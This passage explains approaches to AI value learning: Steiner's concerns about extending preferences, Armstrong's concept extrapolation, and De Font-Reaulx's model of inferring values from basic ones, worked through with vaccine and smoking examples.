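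Steiner's other concern is how the AI would extend preferences to new situations. Someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wants to keep her organs as they are would refuse. With today's medicine, the two wishes lead to nearly the same choices. A commenter thought this was an ordinary machine learning problem that better algorithms would solve. The AI could find cases where plausible extensions differ and ask the person about them. Steiner answered that people's opinions about strange situations are unreliable and often contradictory. Asking would work well for artificial organs, which a patient could discuss with a doctor, but less well for a future that nobody understands yet.

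Another reader mentioned a preference that the method couldn't extend at all. He values positive conscious experiences but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Armstrong agreed that machine learning wasn't ready for such cases. He later worked on what he calls concept extrapolation. One example in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) is how to extend the concept of a hot dog to a new combination of sausage and bread.

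### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx argued in 2025 that people's values are much easier to extend to new cases than they look, because most of them depend on a smaller number of basic ones. For example, De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is sure that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. A scorpion threatens health and bodily safety, which nearly everyone cares about, so the inference doesn't depend on how the cousin has behaved towards scorpions in the past.

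The value of an outcome o is then

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is what o is worth to the person for its own sake, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that o affects. Each impact is the expected value of what happens with respect to x if o occurs, minus the expected value if o doesn't, according to the person's beliefs.

De Font-Reaulx's main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0. If she believes that the vaccine lowers her risk from 20 to 5 percent, it raises her expected value from −20 to −5, an impact of 15 points. An AI with this information can predict that she will want the vaccine, even if she has never had one. It can also use her choice to infer how bad the flu is for her. If the trouble of the injection is worth −9 to her and she gets it anyway, the flu must be at least 60 points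 worse for her than good health, since 15 percent of 60 is 9. This inference would not be possible if the AI treated the vaccine as an end in itself.

The same structure separates what the smoker wants from what she believes. Suppose smoking is worth 30 points to her for its own sake and lung disease is worth −1,000. If she thinks smoking raises her risk of disease by 1 percentage point, smoking's total value to her is 30 − 10, or 20. If the real increase is 15 percentage points, the total should be 30 − 150, or −120. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help such a person smoke or act on what she would want if she knew the facts. Under Armstrong's method, the AI would do the latter. In this case it could also tell her the real figure and see whether she still wants the cigarettes.

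De Font-Reaulx expects this kind of inference to cover unprecedented catastrophes, since they would damage almost everything people care about. This is plausible because nearly any set of basic values would lead to the same preference, which is also why the scorpion is an easy case. The method is less helpful when the preference depends on which values are basic. Someone who values her lungs only because they let her breathe would accept better artificial ones, while someone who also values keeping the body she was born with might not. A person may never have had a reason to decide whether she values this until a surgeon offers her the choice.
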